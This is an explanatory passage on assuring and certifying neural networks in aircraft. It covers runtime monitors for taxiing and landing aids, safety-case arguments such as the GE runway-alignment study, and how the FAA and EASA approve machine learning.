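Cima and colleagues discuss an experimental taxiing system in which a neural network found the centreline. A monitor could stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation showed that it had strayed too far, or if conventional image software put the centreline somewhere substantially different. An autoencoder also looked for unfamiliar images, but the developers did not trust it enough to rely on it for safety. The navigation check is probably the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on the camera or on knowing why the network went wrong.

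### How much a monitor reduces the risk

Consider a function that is wrong once in 1,000 hours and a monitor that misses one error in 10,000. If the misses are independent of the errors:

uncaught errors = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That would meet the limit for a hazardous failure condition. But low sun might both mislead the network and blind the monitor, especially if they use the same camera. If 1 per cent of the network's errors come from conditions like this:

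uncaught errors ≈ 0.01 × 10⁻³ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

The result is 100 times worse because, as with the pair of altimeters, failures can share a cause. A better monitor of the same kind would hardly help, because the rate would still be 10⁻⁵ even if it caught every other error.

To claim 10⁻⁷, the applicant must show that the monitor misses no more than one error in 10,000, including errors with a shared cause. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 30,000 errors without a miss. A network that is wrong once in 1,000 hours would need 30 million hours to make that many errors, the same time needed to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ by testing without a monitor. Engineers can save time by causing errors deliberately, but the errors they think of may be easier to catch than the ones that occur in service.

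### Unfamiliar images in a landing aid

EASA and Daedalean used visual landing guidance as their example in 2020, when they worked out the W-shaped process. The later FAA project included a hazard assessment for two uses of Daedalean's landing aid, one in which it advises a pilot in clear daylight and one in which the aircraft lands itself:

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Landing by itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
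| Wrong guidance, detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong guidance, undetected | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring lost | Major | Catastrophic |
| Monitoring gives false alarms | Minor | Minor |

The grade depends heavily on whether the monitor detects a wrong output, so Balduzzi and colleagues gave the monitoring the same assurance level as the guidance, which was C for advice and A for automatic landing. The minor grades assume that the pilot can see the runway or that the aircraft has another way to land.

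The landing aid finds the runway in the camera image and crops the image around it. Several networks, trained from different random starting points, then estimate the runway's shape and position in the cropped image. The main detector of unfamiliar images combines the networks' estimates of their own uncertainty with how much they disagree. If the total is above a threshold, the system rejects the cropped image.

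Balduzzi and colleagues tested the detector on pictures of real runways and on pictures of other things that the first stage had mistaken for runways:

| Threshold | Real runways accepted | Accepted pictures that showed a runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

At the chosen threshold, the detector rejected about one real runway in 28, and 1.4 per cent of the pictures it accepted did not show a runway. The 1.4 per cent figure would change in flight, because it depends on how often the first stage makes a mistake. Both error rates may also be too low, since the researchers appear to have chosen the threshold using the test pictures. The test covered only one kind of unfamiliar input and did not include others, such as a real runway seen through a cracked lens.

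The detector was not ready for the March 2021 flight tests in Florida, so the researchers flew all 18 approaches with it switched off. Another check, based on the system's calculated uncertainty, did work. On two of four approaches to a runway that was not in the training data, the system found several runways, including a parallel one, and could not determine which was correct. Its uncertainty became very high, and it gave no guidance. Between airports, it also briefly followed a river whose two bridges made it look like a runway with marked ends. A check against satellite position and a runway database should easily catch that mistake.

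A wrong runway width in the database caused a different kind of error. The system uses the width to calculate distance, so if the database listed a 33-metre runway as 30 metres wide, every distance and height would come out about 9 per cent too small. The approach angle and the image of the runway would still be correct. The error was slight in the flight test, but a detector that checks only for unfamiliar images would not have detected it at any size.

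Cofer describes a demonstration in which one aircraft had to avoid another. A neural network planned one escape route and a conventional planner planned another. The monitor predicted where each would lead and chose between them. The tests included a moving storm and a network that engineers had deliberately made defective. Cofer's slides give no success rates, so the demonstration is evidence that the design can work, but not of how reliably it works.

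### False alarms and late switching

A monitor that checks every image has many chances to raise a false alarm. The landing aid processed six images a second, or about 540 in a 90-second approach. If false alarms were independent and each one ended the approach, a monitor that wrongly rejected one image in 10,000 would interrupt about one approach in 19. At the measured rate of one in 28, it would interrupt practically all of them.

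The designer can require three rejections in a row, which adds another third of a second of waiting. If rejections were independent, this would reduce the interruptions to about one approach in 40. Interruptions would actually be more frequent, because the detector tended to reject runways that were far away, very close or hard to see, and such images come one after another.

In the taxiing system, delay determines how early the monitor has to switch. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and a wrong command makes it drift sideways at 1 metre per second. The monitor takes one second to react, and the aircraft then takes three seconds to stop, slowing steadily:

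sideways movement = 1 × 1 + ½ × 1 × 3 = 2.5 metres

The monitor must therefore switch by the time the aircraft is 5.5 metres from the centreline. If a worse command could make the aircraft drift at 3 metres per second, it would move 7.5 metres before stopping, and the monitor would have to switch half a metre from the centreline. Ordinary steering would constantly trigger the monitor, so a fixed limit alone would not be practical. The designer could make the monitor faster, lower the taxiing speed or take the rate of drift into account.

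Switching between the network and the backup can cause problems. If the aircraft stays near the inner limit, control may pass back and forth, and each change may jolt the controls. ASTM tells designers to prevent both the repeated switching and the jolts. A false alarm can also create a hazard if the backup responds by abandoning a landing, because the aircraft then has to fly another approach with less fuel.

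### Functions with no simple backup

Stopping is a good backup for a taxiing aircraft, unless it stops on a runway where another aircraft is about to land. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent. It can climb away from a bad approach, but it eventually has to land, and it may be using a neural network because the airport has no radio landing system to fall back on.

A simple monitor is also hard to build for some vision functions. If a network that looks for other aircraft reports nothing, the sky may be empty or the network may have missed an aircraft, and a monitor would have to find that aircraft to tell the difference. Cima and colleagues show a 12-megapixel image in which a helicopter takes up a single pixel. A detector of unfamiliar images might well classify it as an ordinary picture of the sky. ADS-B provides an independent check, but only on aircraft that broadcast their position.

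A monitor that could find the helicopter by camera would be about as complex as the network and just as hard to assure. Cima and colleagues argue that engineers would probably do better to put that effort into the network.

### Whether a monitor justifies a lower assurance level

For conventional systems, existing rules sometimes let an applicant develop one of two independent parts to a lower assurance level than the other. With a level A monitor, a neural network for automatic landing might then need only level C, which the draft standard ARP6983/ED-324 would cover. Without that reduction, the network would need level A, which the draft does not cover. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores one level A design.

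Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has so far refused to lower a network's assurance level simply because the network is part of a larger system, and that the FAA took the same position on a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. They attribute this mainly to limited experience and the lack of accepted methods, and expect EASA to revisit its limits as methods improve. The FAA example is weak evidence, because that function was already at level D and the only lower level requires no assurance.

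Cima and colleagues give a more technical reason. Limits on a network's error rate hold only for familiar inputs, so the evidence for the network already relies on a monitor to reject unfamiliar ones. An applicant who also used that monitor to justify a lower level would be counting it twice. They conclude that the network, the filter that smooths its output and the detector of unfamiliar inputs should together have a high level, which an outside monitor of the F3269 type can't reduce.

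They also point out that even a perfect monitor doesn't make the network work. This affects safety as well as convenience, because a poor network makes the aircraft depend on its backup more often. If the backup fails once in 10,000 uses:

| Network is wrong | Backup fails when needed |
| --- | --- |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Once in 10 hours | 10⁻⁵ per hour |

Supporters answer that the monitor and backup can be simple enough to assure thoroughly, which nobody can yet do for a large network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that the network may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that the surrounding design prevents this from affecting safety, ideally with a mathematical proof. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assuring the function during development. It also sees a commercial advantage,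 because a company could improve the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval. The idea has some support inside the FAA, and an FAA employee helped Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasons for the 2021 revision.

Cima and colleagues were criticising the earlier edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), which EASA does not recognise as a means of compliance. The revision addresses some of their concerns by requiring designers to analyse delays and coverage, and by advising them not to use a monitor to make up for a badly designed function. It does not solve the problem of functions that have no simple backup.

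The supporters' case is strongest for functions like taxiing, where satellite navigation can detect the danger without the camera and the aircraft can usually stop. Refusing all credit seems too strict there, and Cima and colleagues themselves leave open whether future work could justify some. Refusal is much easier to defend for a landing aid whose monitor uses the same camera as the network. The applicant would have to show how often the same conditions make both the monitor and the network fail, and a test of 18 approaches is far too small to measure that.

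## Writing the safety case: a neural network for runway alignment

A company seeking approval for a system like Daedalean's landing aid might have flight tests, measured error rates, a few mathematical proofs and a monitor with known weaknesses. The regulator would still have to decide whether, taken together, these show that the system is acceptably safe, and the safety case is the company's argument that they do.

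### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. An argument supports one claim with others, called premises. Evidence, such as a test result, supports a premise directly. An assumption is a premise that the applicant states without support.

Michael Holloway of NASA devised a simple way of writing arguments down, using three fixed phrases. Here is an invented example:

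- Believing: the camera system measures the aircraft's position on the runway accurately enough to steer by.
- Is justified by applying: the autopilot can safely correct for any error smaller than 2 metres.
- To these premises: the error stayed below 2 metres in every test; the tests covered the conditions the aircraft will meet; nobody has knocked the camera out of line.

Test results support the first premise. The second is much harder to support. The applicant might assume the third and leave the airline's mechanics to make sure it holds. A critic could accept all three premises and still reject the reasoning, perhaps because the autopilot needs more room on a wet runway.

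Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, distinguish an argument from an assurance case, the larger package that may also contain documents and data. They want engineers to learn to write and assess single arguments before assembling large packages.

With a safety case, unlike a checklist, the applicant has to justify the objectives. A company that develops level A software under DO-178C has to meet 71 objectives that a committee chose, but it doesn't have to explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, think this works well for mature technology, where industry and regulators agree on the objectives. They don't yet agree on objectives for new technology, so the applicant has to propose and defend them, as well as show that it met them.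 This gives the applicant more freedom but makes more work for the regulator. Assessors are also more likely to disagree about whether an argument is convincing than about whether the objectives on a list have been met.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In one approach, the applicant argues that its product has three overarching properties. They came out of a group of experts that the FAA first brought together in December 2015. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, gives the definitions, which in plainer words are:

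- Intent: the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, given what its users, the safety assessment and the regulations require.
- Correctness: the product does what the description says, in all the operating conditions that people can foresee.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Suppose a horn should sound whenever an aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. The written requirement is right and the horn meets it, so the product has intent and correctness. But a programmer has left in a test routine that silences every other cockpit alarm for ten seconds each time the horn starts, so the product lacks innocuity. If someone had mistakenly written 50 feet in the requirement, a horn that met it without the test routine could have correctness and innocuity, but not intent.

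The group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product had the properties. In 2018, trial projects exposed deficiencies in the criteria, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. The approach assumes that a product with all three can't have any other fault that should prevent its approval.

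Critics find the properties too vague to use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls them too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, though engineers could refine them into one. Daw and Holloway reply that the properties are deliberately general, and they list 14 published case studies, five of which involve machine learning. These are mostly trials by researchers and companies. They are good evidence that engineers can write such arguments, but much weaker evidence that a regulator would approve an aircraft because of one.

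### The cameras, the images and the network

In July 2026 the FAA published a study in which GE researchers applied the three properties to a hypothetical system. After touchdown, the system would line up the aircraft's nose with the centre of the runway while the aircraft slows to a stop. The team imagined it as extra help for pilots or as a backup if they became incapacitated, as happened to the pilots of Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

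The study is not FAA policy, and its conclusions are the researchers' own. They assumed DAL A only for research, to test their arguments rigorously. When they scored four candidate systems, they gave safety criticality a weight of 1 and publishability a weight of 9, so their choice does not indicate that GE plans to sell such a system.

The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception subsystem, which consists of an input filter and a neural network. The filter should reject images unlike those used in training. The network uses the remaining images to calculate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system uses the three sets of measurements to determine a correction, and the autopilot carries it out.

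The team took its images and its network from earlier university research. The images show a single runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington state, in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. A simulated camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan recorded one image per second in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. The dataset has 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images.

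The university researchers wanted a network small enough for the proof tool Marabou to analyse, so they simplified the images. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, and shrank each image to 128 by 256 grey pixels. Then they divided each image into 128 squares and kept one number per square, the average of its 16 brightest pixels. The network that reads these 128 numbers has only about 2,300 adjustable parameters.

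They trained one network on each of the four conditions and a fifth on all of them. The table gives each network's loss, which combines the average squared errors in distance and angle, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
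| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The GE team chose the network trained on all four. It did better at night than the network trained only on night images, but its night loss was still four to six times its daylight loss. Keeping the brightest pixels may be part of the reason, since these are probably painted lines by day and lamps by night.

The loss is hard to interpret because it mixes metres with degrees. If it is the sum of the two squared errors, and nearly all of the night figure comes from distance, the typical error at night is √15.7, or about 4 metres. The daytime equivalent is about 1.8 metres. The error would often exceed the invented 2-metre limit above at night, but the study sets no limit of its own.

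The simulated data also don't match the proposed design. None of the training images show the runway from the positions of two of the design's three cameras. An applicant would need new images for those two cameras, as well as real images from many airports.

### From hazards to requirements

The hazard assessment works down from the whole system to the network, and gives two failure conditions at each level:

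| Level | Function lost | Function wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system | No steering correction | Wrong steering correction |
| Perception subsystems | No measurements from any of the three | Dangerously misleading measurements from the three combined |
| Neural network | No output, because the filter rejects images that have changed, for example after a camera update | Wrong output, because of noise, tilt or distortion missing from the training data |

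The team graded all six as catastrophic, whether or not a pilot could override the autopilot. Losing the measurements is therefore as serious as getting wrong ones. A strict input filter protects against misleading measurements, but if the same camera update made all three filters reject their images, the aircraft would have no guidance.

A neural network will sometimes be wrong about a normal image. The GE team accepts this as expected behaviour, but still counts such an error as a failure condition if it can contribute to one at a higher level. Otherwise an applicant could leave the network's most common kind of error out of the hazard assessment on the grounds that nothing had malfunctioned.

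The team then wrote four example requirements, shortened here:

| Applies to | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Perception subsystem | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing |
| Neural network | Compute that angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Training data | Include altered images covering every known natural variation that can affect the output |
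| Flight management system | Announce a failure when all three sets of measurements disagree for 10 consecutive cycles |

The network's requirement follows from the subsystem's requirement, as it would in conventional software. The requirement on the training data comes from the hazard assessment and addresses the danger of noise and distortion. Engineers can't link a particular number in the network to a requirement, so the team places the requirement on the images that produced the numbers. The data requirement covers only known variations, so an unknown one could still mislead the network.

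These are illustrations, and some are too loose for a real project. The first two set no limit on error, so a network whose angle was wrong by 20 degrees would still satisfy them. They also omit the distance from the centreline, which is one of the two quantities the network measures.

The requirement on the flight management system is the main protection against a wrong measurement, and it has larger gaps. If low sun or darkness misleads all three networks in the same way, their measurements agree and no alarm sounds. Even if one camera is right, two that agree on the same wrong position may be enough to prevent the alarm. The ten cycles matter too. At the one image per second of the training data, they would take ten seconds, and an aircraft rolling at a steady 100 knots with its nose 2 degrees off would move sideways by:

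51.4 metres per second × 10 seconds × sin 2° ≈ 18 metres

That is most of the way to the edge of a 45-metre runway. A real system would run much faster, but the requirement sets no time limit. In the version with no pilot to take over, an announcement doesn't keep the aircraft on the runway. The GE team calls its use of three subsystems a simple notional example and says there are other ways to catch a wrong output.

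### The three arguments

The team wrote one argument for each property. All three cover the input filter and the network as a single software component and leave the rest of the aircraft to existing standards.

The argument for intent has several premises. The requirements must be correct, complete and verifiable. The training data must suit the operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect samples. The component must also keep the network from processing inputs outside the scope of its training.

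The premises for correctness cover the training process and the data and results of the final check. The team wants engineers to test the component on the final-check data twice, once after training and once on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The network's developers must not see these data, and the people who do the final check must not use the training data, which could bias their verdict.

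Innocuity is the most awkward property for a neural network. In the example of the horn, an engineer could point to the test routine and say that no requirement called for it. Nobody can pick out the unnecessary parts of a trained network in this way, so the GE team argues indirectly:

1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component, meaning anything it does that could contribute to an unacceptable effect.
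2. A requirement, either on the component or on the equipment that receives its output, deals with each failure condition.
3. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable effect.

The logic is sound if engineers also meet those requirements. But nearly all the difficulty is in the first premise, because an applicant can't easily know that its list of failure conditions is complete. The team concedes in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for systems in real-world environments. It also describes its own list of six conditions as incomplete.

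### Which premises have evidence

The arguments are templates, and the GE team does not claim to have completed them. This is roughly how much support the study offers for the main premises:

| Premise | Support in the study |
| --- | --- |
| The requirements are correct and complete | Four examples, with no permitted errors |
| The training data suit the operating conditions | Simulated images of one runway from one camera position |
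| The component meets its requirements | Losses on simulated test images, with no limit to compare them against |
| The component works on the aircraft's computer | None |
| The safety assessment identifies every failure condition | A hazard assessment with six examples |
| A requirement deals with each failure condition | Two examples, one on the training data and one on the flight management system |
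| Images receive the same preparation in training and in flight | Assumed, for engineers to verify with the camera equipment |
| The flight management system meets its own requirement | Assumed, for engineers to verify separately |

It is reasonable to assume the last two for now, because they concern conventional equipment and software that existing standards can handle, but the applicant must still verify them before approval. Under Holloway's definitions, applicants can also state, without justification, that the people who want the product know enough to describe what it should do. That assumption is questionable for a network that must recognise a runway in any weather.

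Some of the missing evidence would be hard for anyone to supply. The researchers' open questions include how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to design the filter, how to test whether data are representative, and how to detect a network's failures in flight.

### The earlier battery monitor

The same team had begun with an easier case, a DAL D system whose failures were no worse than minor. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) applied the three properties to a backup battery that keeps the flight recorder running for several minutes if the aircraft loses power. Two small networks estimate the battery's charge and how much it has aged, so the battery needs fewer maintenance checks.

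DO-178C requires little scrutiny of the detailed design at level D, and the team treated training data as the equivalent of that design. It therefore dropped two of its 11 premises: that the training data contained nothing malicious, and that the developers had used the intended data. The team proposed to support six of the remaining nine with a reviewer's check of documents or data, and the other three with test results. A level A case would almost certainly have to cover the training data, and the 2026 argument for intent requires the data to be free of malicious and incorrect samples.

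The earlier example was in one way more precise than the runway study, because it set a requirement that an engineer can test. The battery monitor had to call for maintenance when the battery's health fell below 70 per cent, with a tolerance of 1 percentage point either way.

The team had data from only four batteries, and trained the network for charge on one of them. Daw and Holloway report that the battery project established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data were only partly representative. This is odd because innocuity in the 2023 argument depended on correctness, meaning that the component meets its requirements. Either the team changed the argument later, or the demonstration of innocuity was less complete than it sounds. Daw and Holloway take the outcome as a sign that the method is good at finding gaps, which is fair, since a team that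 only wanted a favourable answer could have played down the limits of the data.

### NASA's list and the York method

The GE arguments set out what an applicant must show but not how to show it. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), lists kinds of evidence an applicant can provide. These include records of the requirements, the data, the choice of algorithm, the network's complexity and its integration into the aircraft, with checks on each. The applicant should measure performance during and after development, and again once the network is in the form that will run on the aircraft. Each record needs a statement that someone else can verify, so a file of test images isn't evidence until the applicant says what it establishes. The list covers only networks that learn from labelled examples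 and stop learning before use. Agogino and colleagues say that it isn't comprehensive, and they don't address what a level A applicant would most need to know, which is how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, combines a development process with patterns for the safety case. Engineers work from the safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, filling in part of a ready-made argument at each stage. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes the patterns as a way to produce structured evidence throughout development. An applicant who uses AMLAS is less likely to forget a stage than one who starts from scratch. The method isn't specific to aviation, so an aircraft manufacturer would have to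 connect it to assurance levels and existing standards. Engineers can also end up treating the argument as another checklist if they don't ask whether it suits their system.

### Looking for support and missing the danger

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people with this task tend to notice evidence for their conclusion and overlook or explain away the rest. She prefers methods in which engineers start by looking for ways the system could cause harm.

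Her critics have to account for the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had already produced a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the accident. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave did not recommend abandoning safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter and to be called "risk cases".

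The runway study partly avoids this problem because its argument for innocuity begins with a hazard assessment. But someone trying to complete the argument could easily fall into the same habit with the three cameras, looking for situations in which one network is wrong and the other two catch the error, when a critic would look for a situation that misleads all three.

One reply is to have someone other than the author assess the argument. Wasson and Holloway treat assessment as a separate task from writing, with its own method. The author can make assessment easier by writing what *Property Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs* (2024) calls an efficient argument, one whose flaws, if any, a sceptic can easily identify. That favours precise claims such as "the error is below 2 metres" over vague ones such as "the network is robust". But independence alone is not enough. QinetiQ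 was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it too had failed to do its job properly.

Authors can also record their doubts in the case. Engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a gap, weakness or counterargument that would undermine a claim if it proved correct. For the runway system, one defeater would be "All three networks may fail in low sun." The applicant could answer it with tests in low sun, or add a source of position data that doesn't use cameras. If neither removes the doubt, it stays in the case for the regulator to see. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Späth, Varchev and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments of this kind for three aviation systems and, according to the GE team, uses defeaters to assess the uncertainty in them. Recording doubts probably helps against overconfidence, but authors can only record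 the ones they think of.

A further reply is to attach a number to each claim. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses the example of an aircraft following a runway centreline, and treats the uncertainty in a measured property as a statement of how much confidence the evidence justifies. Numbers can be sobering when an argument has many premises. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the eight premises in the table above. If their errors are independent:

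confidence that all eight are true = 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

If the errors aren't independent, the figure could be anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent, though a reader might expect eight well-supported premises to give near certainty. The 95 per cent confidence in each premise is also hard to justify. Statistics can supply it for a test result, but for a premise such as "the safety assessment identifies every failure condition", it is only someone's opinion. The GE team lists how to give a neural network a failure probability like a sensor's as an open question, so some figures that should rest on measurement would also be opinions.

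## How the FAA and EASA approve machine learning in aircraft

Neither the FAA nor EASA has a finished rule for machine learning in aircraft, so a company has to agree with each regulator on how to judge the safety case for a trained network. The FAA prefers to settle this on individual projects and write general policy afterwards. EASA began with general guidance and is turning it into rules, partly because EU law requires it to.

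### The FAA's roadmap

In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that the FAA publish a plan for AI, because companies did not know what the agency would accept. The agency held a series of meetings with industry, and in July 2024 its head of aviation safety signed the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It is a plan, not a rule, and contains seven principles:

- Use existing aviation rules and methods unless they prove inadequate.
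- Deal with safety, and leave wider social questions to others.
- Treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, not as a person.
- Treat models that stop learning before approval ("learned AI") separately from models that go on learning in service ("learning AI").
- Introduce AI step by step and adjust the methods with experience.
- Gain that experience where the risk is low.
- Use industry standards where they are suitable.

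The FAA expects its existing equipment rules to be adequate for learned AI. A neural network, like any other equipment, would have to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. But the means of compliance has to change, because the agency accepts that its guidance on software and complex hardware doesn't work for a trained model.

Even with social questions set aside, bias can be a safety problem. The FAA gives the example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnic groups than for others. The designer must show that the system works for all pilots.

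The advice not to treat AI as a person is also about safety. When automation takes over a pilot's task, the designer becomes responsible for it, and calling the automation a colleague can obscure this. The FAA says "AI cannot be a copilot", although it can do the work of an autopilot. Pilots might also expect the software to fail as a person would. A tired copilot usually slows down and misses a few calls before failing, but a network may identify one runway correctly and misjudge the next without warning.

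Low risk can mean a less critical function or a less critical aircraft. For a small drone, the FAA thinks DAL D may be enough even for a system that could cause a loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure would normally require DAL A. A company can learn a lot by flying its network on drones, but a drone approval would not carry over to an airliner.

The FAA uses the term AI broadly. It describes the risk models in ACAS X as products of machine learning, although engineers calculated the system's table by optimising against a model they had specified themselves. This broad definition matters because the FAA wants applicants to tell it about any AI they plan to use.

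### Issue papers and the policy that was to follow

An FAA issue paper records how a novel certification question will be settled in one project. It normally sets out the question, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the conclusion. The FAA generally keeps issue papers private because they can contain a company's confidential design information, so a competitor may never learn exactly what the agency accepted. If the existing rules contain no suitable requirement, the FAA can add a special condition, which it publishes.

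The FAA planned to turn its experience with issue papers into general policy in stages:

| Planned document | Purpose | Date in the roadmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List the points that the FAA and an applicant should discuss | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Record settled policy for particular uses, after several projects | Early 2026 |
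| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, harmonised with other regulators | None |

The policy statement was also to commit the FAA to direct involvement in AI projects because they are novel. For the 737 MAX, by contrast, the agency left much of the approval work to Boeing employees.

There is little public sign of these documents. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject on 28 September 2026, although the agency could have opened and closed a consultation earlier, or shared drafts only with applicants. The FAA has mainly published research, such as the June 2026 review of assurance methods and the July 2026 study of runway alignment. Trung Pham, the FAA's adviser on AI, told Adams in *I'm Here to Learn* that technical documents drawn from industry projects and funded research would come after the roadmap. Such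 documents can help an applicant prepare an argument, but they don't commit the FAA to accepting it.

A bill introduced in the U.S. House in February 2026 would direct the FAA to create stable policy on subjects that come up often in the issue papers and special conditions it writes for individual projects. The bill covers aircraft certification in general and would require such policy only "to the extent practicable".

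### The cruise-level function

The best-documented FAA project on machine learning concerns a modest piece of advice, which is the altitude at which to cruise. An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most economical altitude tends to rise during the flight, but the wind may be better lower down. The quantity to compare is:

fuel per nautical mile = fuel per hour ÷ ground speed

Suppose an aircraft at 35,000 feet would burn 2,500 kilograms of fuel an hour at a ground speed of 450 knots. That is 5.56 kilograms per nautical mile. At 39,000 feet it would burn only 2,400 kilograms an hour, but a stronger headwind would reduce its ground speed to 420 knots, so it would burn 5.71 kilograms per nautical mile. Flying at the lower altitude would save about 160 kilograms over 1,000 nautical miles. A thorough program would repeat this calculation for many altitudes and for each part of the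 route.

Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a calculation that needed a lot of computation. The function, called Recommended Cruise Level, suggests an altitude, and the pilot decides whether to use it. Collins and the FAA classified the function as Design Assurance Level (DAL) D.

Collins deliberately picked an easy function. Kyle Ford, a Collins engineer, told an industry panel in October 2025 that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function offered pilots nothing new, but Collins still spent more than a year working on it with the FAA.

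Collins began by submitting a white paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it covered:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how the company collected and selected them, and the tools and settings it used in training;
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The paper covers only the neural-network version of this function and applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

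Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, conclude that existing processes can certify machine learning. The issue paper supports a slightly weaker conclusion. It settles what Collins may use as proof, but the company would still have to supply that proof for a finished product and get approval both for the equipment and for installing it in a type of aircraft. Evans calls the function the company's first "certifiable" machine-learning component, which means that it can be certified, not that it has been. Neither Bezzecchi and colleagues nor Evans report that Collins has completed these steps, and there is no public evidence that the function is in service.

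The case shows that the FAA will consider a neural network under its present rules. It says much less about more critical functions, because three things made it easier:

- DO-178C demands little at level D. The FAA therefore did not have to settle what should replace structural coverage and design review for a neural network, which is the main difficulty at higher levels.
- Collins was replacing an existing calculation, which could presumably supply the right answer for as many test cases as the company wanted. Nobody has a formula that gives the right answer for a camera image.
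- Most wrong answers would only waste fuel. A recommendation to fly too high for the aircraft's weight would be more serious, but the pilot can compare it with the maximum altitude in the performance data.

The FAA wanted to study three common uses of AI: efficiently replacing a difficult calculation, recognising features in an image, and perceiving the aircraft's surroundings. The cruise-level function is the first kind, which is the easiest of the three to check.

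### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies an AI system partly by how authority is divided between the software and the person using it. EASA (2026) described the main levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators in September, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions. The cockpit examples here are invented:

| Level | Role of the software | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting engine data for later study |
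| 1A | Assists a person | Marking other aircraft in a camera image |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Ranking airports for a diversion |
| 2A and 2B | Decides or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person | Changing the route around a storm while the pilot supervises |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Landing the aircraft while someone on the ground watches |
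| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Landing the aircraft with nobody watching |

Cooperating software (2A) carries out tasks that people have assigned to it in advance, while collaborating software (2B) works with the pilot towards a shared goal and can help revise the plan.

A system's level does not indicate how dangerous an error would be, so EASA uses safety impact as a separate criterion, as it does for conventional equipment. Suggesting the wrong diversion airport at level 1B, for example, could be much worse than a clumsy detour at level 2A. EASA also told the Asian and Pacific regulators that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

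The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority". It opposes any rule that might be read as giving AI even limited operational authority, which Level 2 seems to do. But conventional autopilots also act under supervision, so the association's case is stronger against "black box" systems whose reasoning nobody can follow.

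### From guidance to European rules

EASA's concept papers of 2021 and March 2024 are not binding, but EASA says it already applies them to real projects through special conditions. EASA and the applicant use a certification review item, which is similar in purpose to an FAA issue paper, to record how the project will meet them. For now, both regulators approve machine learning one project at a time, but EASA applicants can read most of the objectives beforehand.

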